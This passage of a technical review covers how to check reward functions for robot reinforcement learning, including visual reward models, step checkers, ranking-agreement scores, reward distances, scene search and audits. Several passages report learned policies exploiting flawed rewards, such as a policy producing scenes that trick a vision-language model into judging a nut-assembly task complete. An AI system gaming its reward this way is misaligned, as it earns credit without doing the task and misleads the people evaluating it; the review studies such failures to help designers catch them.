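If the check detects a problem, training for less time is a poor solution. Wrong-drawer failures under Robometer increased steadily as the policy moved away from its starting point, so stopping early reduces the harm but also gives up some of the success. Subtracting the score for "open the top drawer" from the score for "open the middle drawer" made the problem worse, because Robometer's scores depend so little on which drawer the instruction names.

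Luo and colleagues instead changed the video frames before Robometer scored them. After each attempt, they restored the simulator to the moment of each frame, returned every object that the instruction did not name to its original position, and rendered the frame again. If the robot had opened only the upper drawer, which the instruction did not name, the new frames showed that drawer in its original position, so the robot earned little reward for opening it.

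On the starting policy's drawer attempts, this lowered the average score for wrong-drawer failures from 0.61 to 0.19, below the new overall average of 0.27. The average score for successes barely changed, at 0.61. The check therefore predicted that wrong-drawer failures would not increase during training, and they did not.

| Task | Reward | Success before and after | Wrong-object failures before and after |
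|---|---|---|---|
| Drawer, simulated | Robometer | 17% → 27% | 14% → 25% |
| Drawer, simulated | Robometer with objects put back | 17% → 31% | 14% → 16% |
| Stacking, target first, near-red decoy | Robometer with objects put back | 19% → 82% | 20% → 0% |

On the physical arm, policies trained in simulation with this reward opened the wrong drawer in 10.8% of attempts, compared with 24.2% for the original Robometer policies. The two sets of policies had similar success rates. Drawing the frames again without resetting the objects did not help, so the benefit came from the reset.

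A simpler rule, which gave no reward if any unnamed object had moved more than 1 mm, failed on the drawer task. The starting policy succeeded in 88 of 512 attempts, but in 85 of those it also moved another drawer more than 1 mm. After training with the rule, it succeeded in 25 of 512.

Resetting the objects requires a simulator that stores their positions, so a laboratory that trains only on a physical robot cannot use this remedy directly. In the second drawer study, a small classifier trained on attempts labelled as successes or failures also raised success without increasing wrong-drawer failures. The simulator supplied the labels, but people could label videos of a real robot instead.

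The repair also removes evidence of side effects. If the robot knocks over a glass while opening the right drawer, the new frames show the glass standing upright, and the robot gets full credit. The original Robometer might not have penalised the fallen glass either, but after the reset it cannot. A separate penalty for disturbing other objects could account for such side effects, but it would need a sensible tolerance, as the failure of the 1 mm rule shows.

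### Asking whether a step is finished

Using a vision-language model's estimate of progress as the only reward can fail outright. In *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026), a policy was trained on a nut-assembly task using the scores of an unguided vision-language model. Its predicted reward rose, but it never completed the task. The model repeatedly classified the task as complete too early, and the policy learned to produce scenes that triggered this error.

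*RoboStep* (Zhang, Yi and colleagues, 2026) compared several visual rewards on 75 simulated tasks, training every policy from scratch. Average success was 4.4% with Robometer, 8.1% with RoboReward, 11.8% with the best of the five visual progress rewards, and 49.0% with the paper's own method.

RoboStep uses the vision-language model more narrowly, to check from images whether each step of a task is finished. A language model first splits the task into steps, such as grasping a cube and then lifting it, and writes a reward for each. When the vision-language model classifies the current step as finished during training, the robot gets a bonus and the next step's reward takes over.

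The comparison favours RoboStep because its rewards within each step use exact positions from the simulator, while Robometer and RoboReward work from images alone. The low scores are consistent with the good results on physical arms, because those robots started from policies that could already do the task some of the time. A policy that starts from scratch moves erratically, and its movements probably look unlike anything in the reward model's training videos.

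Zhang and colleagues also measured which mistakes do the most damage by adding errors to an otherwise accurate step checker. With no errors, policies succeeded 94.0% of the time. Success fell to 66.0% when the checker rejected 30% of finished steps, and to 21.8% when it accepted 30% of unfinished steps. A wrongly rejected step can pass at the next check, but a wrongly accepted one earns the bonus and sends the robot on to the next step before the current one is finished.

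Frequent checking can therefore do harm. If a checker wrongly accepts an unfinished step 5% of the time and its errors are independent, it has a 64% chance of at least one wrong acceptance in 20 checks (1 − 0.95^20). On one group of tasks, policies succeeded 12.7% of the time with a check every 16 steps and 31.4% of the time with a check every 128. The other two groups did not show this pattern clearly.

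Average success was higher with the visual checker than with rules based on positions in the simulator: 51.9% against 39.5% on tasks with liquids, and 31.5% against 27.0% on tasks with cloth and other soft objects. Recognising a folded towel in a picture is much easier than writing a rule for when a towel has been folded.

Results on a physical robot were modest. Across four short tasks, policies succeeded 25.0% of the time when the visual checker told them the current step, and 16.7% of the time when it did not. *Harnessing VLM in Embodied RL* (2026) reports more encouraging results with a physical Franka arm that learned to close a drawer, pick up an apple and stack a cube. A vision-language model judged only whether each attempt had succeeded, which a person would otherwise have done by pressing a key. As training went on, the success rate rose steadily and people had to step in less often.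 With RoboReward, which had trouble telling a near miss from a success, people had to keep stepping in and the success rate did not improve reliably.

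## Checking a reward before the robot is used

A team can check a reward at several points before a robot acts on it in someone's home. The easiest checks should come first, because a reward that fails them needs changing before training. Knox and colleagues' eight sanity checks are the easiest, since they need only the written reward and some arithmetic. The table lists the others in the order a team could run them.

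| Check | What it needs | What it can catch | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compare the reward's ranking of trajectories with people's | A dozen or more varied trajectories and someone to rank them | Wrong weights, and omissions that show up in the sample | Behaviour absent from the sample |
| Measure the distance to another reward | A reference reward and a broad sample of steps | Differences that scale and shaping would hide | Errors on steps that are rare in the sample |
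| Search for scenes in which the reward misbehaves | A simulator that can rearrange the scene, and a designer's time | Failures in scenes that look easy | Objects and effects the simulator lacks |
| Measure outcomes outside the reward | Sensors or simulator logs | Harm that hardly lowers the return | Anything nobody measures |
| Audit before release and monitor in use | Auditors and incident reports | Behaviour that people recognise as wrong when they see it | Rare failures and invisible harm |

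### Comparing rankings

Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, proposed a score for how well a reward agrees with a person. The person ranks some trajectories, or compares some pairs of them, and a program orders the same pairs by their returns. The score, which they call the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient, is

(P − Q) / √[(P + Q + X)(P + Q + Y)].

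P is the number of pairs that have the same order in the person's ranking and the reward's ranking, and Q is the number that have opposite orders. X is the number of pairs tied only in the reward's ranking, and Y is the number tied only in the person's. The score is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for reversed ones.

In one worked example, a car can complete a trip, stay parked, crash, or take a gamble with a 90% chance of completing the trip and a 10% chance of crashing. Completing the trip has a return of 10 and crashing has a return of −50, so the gamble's expected return is 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4.

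| Option | Return | Rank under the reward | Person's rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successful trip | 10 | 1 | 1 |
| Gamble | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| Parked car | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| Crash | −50 | 4 | 4 |

The four options make six pairs. The rankings agree on five and differ on one, so the score is (5 − 1)/6 ≈ 0.67. The reversal is serious because a car that crashed on one trip in ten would get more reward by driving than by staying parked.

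The score doesn't measure how serious a reversal is, because every pair counts equally. Suppose a reward ranks 12 trajectories correctly except that it puts the worst one at the top. This reverses 11 of the 66 pairs, so the score is (55 − 11)/66, again about 0.67. But a capable policy would choose the worst behaviour every time. A team should look at the reversed pairs, starting with those that involve the highest returns.

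The score depends just as much on which trajectories are compared. If people rank the four runs with the sponge and the kitchen table from best to worst as the careful run, the heavy-handed run, the run with extra crumbs, and the run that breaks a glass, the engineer's reward agrees with them on two pairs and disagrees on four, for a score of −0.33. If the team had recorded only the careful and heavy-handed runs, the score would have been 1.

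Muslimani and colleagues recommend using different kinds of trajectories, for example from policies partly trained on different rewards. In their test game, played on a four-by-four grid, scores from 12 trajectories correlated strongly with scores from 1,200. A robot in a kitchen can go wrong in many more ways, so 12 may not be enough there. The trajectories in each pair should also start under the same conditions, because potential-based shaping can otherwise change which one ranks higher.

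This check requires no training on the reward. *CoRe* (2026) uses a similar comparison with preference labels to choose between automatically written rewards. Judging those rewards by task completion requires extra training and can accept a policy that strikes with a hammer's handle.

### Two studies with practitioners

Muslimani and colleagues asked 11 reinforcement learning practitioners to choose between pairs of rewards for the hunger-and-thirst game that Booth and colleagues had used. When participants saw only the reward functions, 65% of their choices were the reward that trained better policies. When they also saw the coefficient, this rose to 93%, and their reported workload fell from 3.19 to 1.96 on a seven-point scale. The "expert" ranking used to compute the coefficient came from the game's true measure of success, so it lacked the inconsistencies of a real person's ranking. The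 comparison also left out the time a person would need to produce a ranking.

In *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) set a harder task. Eleven other practitioners had to choose eight reward weights for Lunar Lander, a simulation of landing a spacecraft on a pad. All eleven could see the returns of trajectories that an expert had compared, and six also saw the coefficient.

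Policies trained on the final rewards landed on the pad in 63% of attempts when the designer had seen the coefficient and 20% when they had not. The difference was statistically significant (p = 0.042), but its size is very uncertain because the groups had only six and five people. Policies trained on the simulator's own reward succeeded in every attempt. Workload was 30% lower with the coefficient, though participants who had it still adjusted their weights 44 times on average, compared with 50 for the others. The researchers assumed that the eight features were sufficient, so the study tested whether the coefficient helps designers set weights but did not test whether it reveals a missing feature.

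They also turned the coefficient into a training objective by replacing the count of pairs with a smooth function of the difference in returns. Weights learned this way from 148 human comparisons led to 70% success, compared with 50% for the usual loss, but the difference was not significant. A team that tunes or trains a reward to raise its score should set some comparisons aside for testing, because the score on the comparisons it used is no longer an independent check.

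### Distances between reward functions

Two rewards can look very different on paper and still lead to the same behaviour, because one is a rescaled or shaped version of the other. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, introduced a distance that ignores both changes, called EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison). It first converts each reward R into a standard form:

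C(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)].

The capital letters S, A and S′ stand for states and actions drawn at random, and E averages over them. If a designer adds shaping of γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to R, the second term cancels the part with Φ(s′), the third cancels the part with Φ(s), and the leftover averages cancel each other. The standard form therefore stays the same. EPIC then computes the correlation ρ between the two standard forms over a sample of steps and converts it into a distance:

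D = √((1 − ρ)/2).

The distance is 0 for equivalent rewards, about 0.71 for uncorrelated ones and 1 for opposites.

Gleave and colleagues prove that a small distance limits how much return a robot can lose by optimising one reward instead of the other. The loss is at most

16 K ‖R‖ D / (1 − γ),

where ‖R‖ is the typical size of the reward and K measures how much more often the optimal policies take a step than the sample does. For a reward of size 1 and γ = 0.99, the limit is 1,600 × K × D. No policy can lose more than 200 points if every reward is between −1 and 1. Now suppose an optimal policy is certain, at some moment, to take a step that makes up one millionth of the sample. K is then at least a million, and the limit is below 200 only if D is below 0.000000125.

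An experiment in a simulated maze shows that this is a practical problem. Gleave and colleagues designed a reward called Mirage, which matched the true reward except near one spot that gave more reward than the goal. They measured its distance from the true reward on steps from a random policy, then on a mixture of random and expert behaviour. The last column gives the true return of policies trained on each reward, and values closer to zero are better.

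| Reward | Distance, random behaviour | Distance, mixture | Return after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | about 0 | about 0 | −5.19 |
| Learned from comparisons | 0.069 | 0.057 | −5.57 |
| Mirage | 0.017 | 0.397 | −30.4 |

On random behaviour, Mirage appeared four times closer to the true reward than the learned reward did, but the policy trained on it was far worse. The random policy rarely reached the spot. The mixture of expert and random steps reached it more often, because the expert steps took the robot round the wall and the random steps led it away from the goal.

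Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, found that EPIC's limit on lost return grows with the overall size of the reward, even if most of that reward is the same whatever the robot does. They prove that EPIC gives no limit relative to the gap in return between the best and worst policies, and define a family of distances that does. Across 49,152 pairs of rewards in small random environments, one of these distances had a correlation of 0.856 with lost return, compared with 0.778 for EPIC.

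These distances between rewards depend on the transition rule, so a team has to compute them for the environment where the robot will work. They are also hard to estimate outside small environments. For a simulated arm, the estimated distance between the true reward and a shaped version of it was about 0.90, but the correct value is 0. The estimates put five rewards in the expected order, so they may help a team compare candidates, but they can't establish that any one candidate is correct.

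Outside benchmarks, a team has no true reward to compare a learned one against. Gleave and colleagues suggest comparing rewards learned by different methods and placing more trust in those that agree. But rewards that agree may all omit the same thing, for instance if none of the data contains a glass. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) adds that EPIC evaluates learned rewards on steps outside their training data, where their values are inaccurate. For most robots, ranking varied trajectories is a more useful check.

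### Searching for revealing scenes

A ranking can only cover scenes that somebody chose. *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (He and Dragan, 2021) builds on inverse reward design and has a program choose the scenes.

1. The designer writes a reward that works in the scenes chosen so far.
2. The program treats it as evidence and estimates how probable each possible true reward is.
3. It draws many candidate scenes at random and calculates how much the designer's answer in each would reduce its uncertainty.
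4. It shows the designer the most informative scene and the robot's planned behaviour there. The designer revises the reward, and the loop repeats.

The program measures uncertainty as entropy, H, in bits. The expected gain from a scene M is

gain(M) = H(w) − E[H(w | the designer's answer in M)].

If the delivery robot's weight for hitting a toy is equally likely to be −5, 0 or +5, the uncertainty is log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 bits. Testing a room without toys gives no information about this weight. In a room with a toy, a designer who makes no mistakes has a one in three chance of asking for the detour, which shows that the weight is −5. If the designer doesn't ask for the detour, 0 and +5 both remain possible, leaving 1 bit of uncertainty. The expected remaining uncertainty is 2/3 of a bit, so the expected information gain is about 0.92 bits. The program therefore proposes the room with the toy.

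The simulator has to be able to place a toy, and the reward needs a weight for toys, but nobody has to suspect beforehand that toys are a problem. If the designer sees a failure that no feature covers, they can add a feature, and the program then reinterprets all their earlier answers.

He and Dragan tested the method on a simulated car that had to merge into the leftmost lane among other vehicles and traffic cones. With simulated designers, the method led to significantly better driving in new scenes than choosing random scenes or the most crowded ones. In one informative scene, the car crashed on a nearly empty road with two other vehicles, a case that an engineer who tested only heavy traffic would have skipped.

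Fourteen robotics experts from the researchers' own institution then designed rewards over four rounds with each way of choosing scenes. The researchers counted how often cars using these rewards broke seven rules, such as not colliding and not leaving the road. Rewards designed with the most informative scenes led to the fewest violations on average. A search for rule violations alone would have missed some of the scenes that the experts rated as the clearest failures, because the car broke none of the seven rules in them, though in several it narrowly avoided a collision.

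The method requires solving a planning problem for every possible reward in every candidate scene. With 100 possible rewards and 200 scenes, that is 20,000 problems before each question to the designer. He and Dragan could solve them all at once because their driving simulator was simple. Training a policy for each problem would be impractical, so the method is better suited to robots that plan with a known model than to robots that learn by trial and error.

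### Measuring what the reward leaves out

Once a policy exists, the team can measure outcomes that are not part of its reward. He and Dragan kept their seven rules out of the reward, partly because breaking a rule is sometimes right, as when a car brakes hard on detecting an accident, and partly because the rules covered only some bad driving. Tailgating, for example, broke none of them.

Contact force is an obvious thing to measure for a household robot. The team should record its peak as well as its average, because a brief spike like the one from the BIRD benchmark's care robot hardly changes the average.

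Safety standards can supply some of the limits. ISO/TS 15066 covers how much force and pressure different parts of the body can tolerate from an industrial robot that works beside people, and the 2025 edition of ISO 10218, the main safety standard for industrial robots, incorporated this material. ISO 13482 covers personal care robots. Force limits don't cover damage such as a broken glass or a stained carpet, so a team still needs its own measures for these.

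A log of every object that moved is useful because it includes objects nobody thought to list as fragile, such as a glass the robot sweeps to the floor. Luo and colleagues' 1 mm rule spoiled training, but in a test the same threshold would only give someone more runs to review. For a visual reward, their pre-training check applies the same idea to attempts on the wrong object.

### Audits, monitoring and public records

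People can also judge whole runs without a fixed list of measures. Bharadhwaj proposes that several auditors divide each run into short stretches and mark every stretch as acceptable or not. The robot would come with a sheet listing the share of acceptable stretches for each task, so a buyer could decide where to use it.

Auditors can object when the robot breaks a glass, even if nobody had listed that problem, but the share of stretches they accept doesn't show how bad the damage was. If the robot injures someone in one of the 360 ten-second stretches in an hour of work, and auditors accept the rest, the share is still 99.7%. The sheet should therefore also describe the worst stretches. Bharadhwaj also suggests that auditors switch the robot to another reward during training whenever they reject a stretch, but acknowledges that people can't watch for hours or days and that someone has to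 devise the alternative rewards. Bharadhwaj reports no experiment testing the proposal.

No audit can rule out rare failures. A robot that completes 300 independent trials without a failure could still fail up to about 1% of the time. Monitoring after release adds trials under real conditions. Pan and colleagues' detectors could flag a policy that starts to behave unlike a trusted one, though none worked on every task. Waymo's school-bus fault, which appeared only after a software update, is a reason to repeat the checks after every update.

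Outsiders can question a reward only if they know what it is. In *Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports*, Gilbert, Dean and colleagues (2022) propose that developers publish a Reward Report describing what a system optimises. It would list the measures the designers considered, explain why they chose the states, actions and rewards, and state what would lead them to revise the report after release. The intended readers include regulators, standards agencies and civil society groups. Gilbert and colleagues want these reports to become part of the oversight of systems in safety-critical areas, where courts could also use them.

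For the table-wiping robot, the report would list dirt, time and pressure. A reader who keeps glasses on the table might notice that the list omits breakage, which the engineer overlooked. Such a report works best for handwritten rewards. If the reward is a neural network, the report can describe the training data and the instructions given to the people who compared clips, but nobody can find an omission by inspecting the network's weights.

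### Outcomes that nobody thought of

Every check can catch an outcome only if someone thinks of it or it occurs in the data. Rankings and audits need the least foresight because people can recognise harm they had not listed, but the harm must occur in a run. A search for scenes can produce such a run if the simulator includes the relevant object. None of the studies counted how many omitted attributes its method uncovered, so the evidence on how much these checks help is indirect.

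Asking better questions at the start can make the list of outcomes longer. Shi and Knox (2026), in *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions*, recommend writing down every objective and asking why each one matters. For example, a team might want a car to avoid traffic in order to save time, and to drive smoothly so that passengers are comfortable. The team then finds a way to measure each underlying objective. To shorten the list, the method drops an outcome if the reward already covers all of its causes. This is risky if the team has missed a cause. For example, it might assume that comfort depends only on speed and braking, and overlook potholes. Shi and Knox describe the process and its mathematics, but have not tested whether it helps people think of more outcomes.

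*Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill, 2026) uses language models for part of this work. One model plays the people affected and another plays a facilitator, and together they propose features and a plausible range for each. The method then creates hypothetical trajectories by drawing a total for each feature from its range, and a person or a model compares them. For example, a team could ask whether a clean table is worth a broken glass without having to record a robot breaking one.

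The researchers tested the method on the insulin task that Pan and colleagues used, with a true reward that put the patient's health first. When a language model wrote the reward directly from a description of the goals, the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient averaged 0.27 and varied widely between runs. The coefficient averaged 0.85 when a model used the same description to compare invented trajectories. The method also did better than writing the reward directly in most other cases, but it did worse on one traffic task.

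The method is much better at turning stated goals into a reward, but these results are weaker evidence that it finds forgotten goals. The researchers generated the descriptions from the true reward, so the descriptions probably already included the important concerns. They calculated the scores on trajectories from policies trained with the true reward, and these probably contain little reward hacking. They did not train policies on the new rewards. They have also not yet tested whether people can choose sensibly between invented trajectories, some of which may be physically impossible. The proposed features are limited to what the robot observes.
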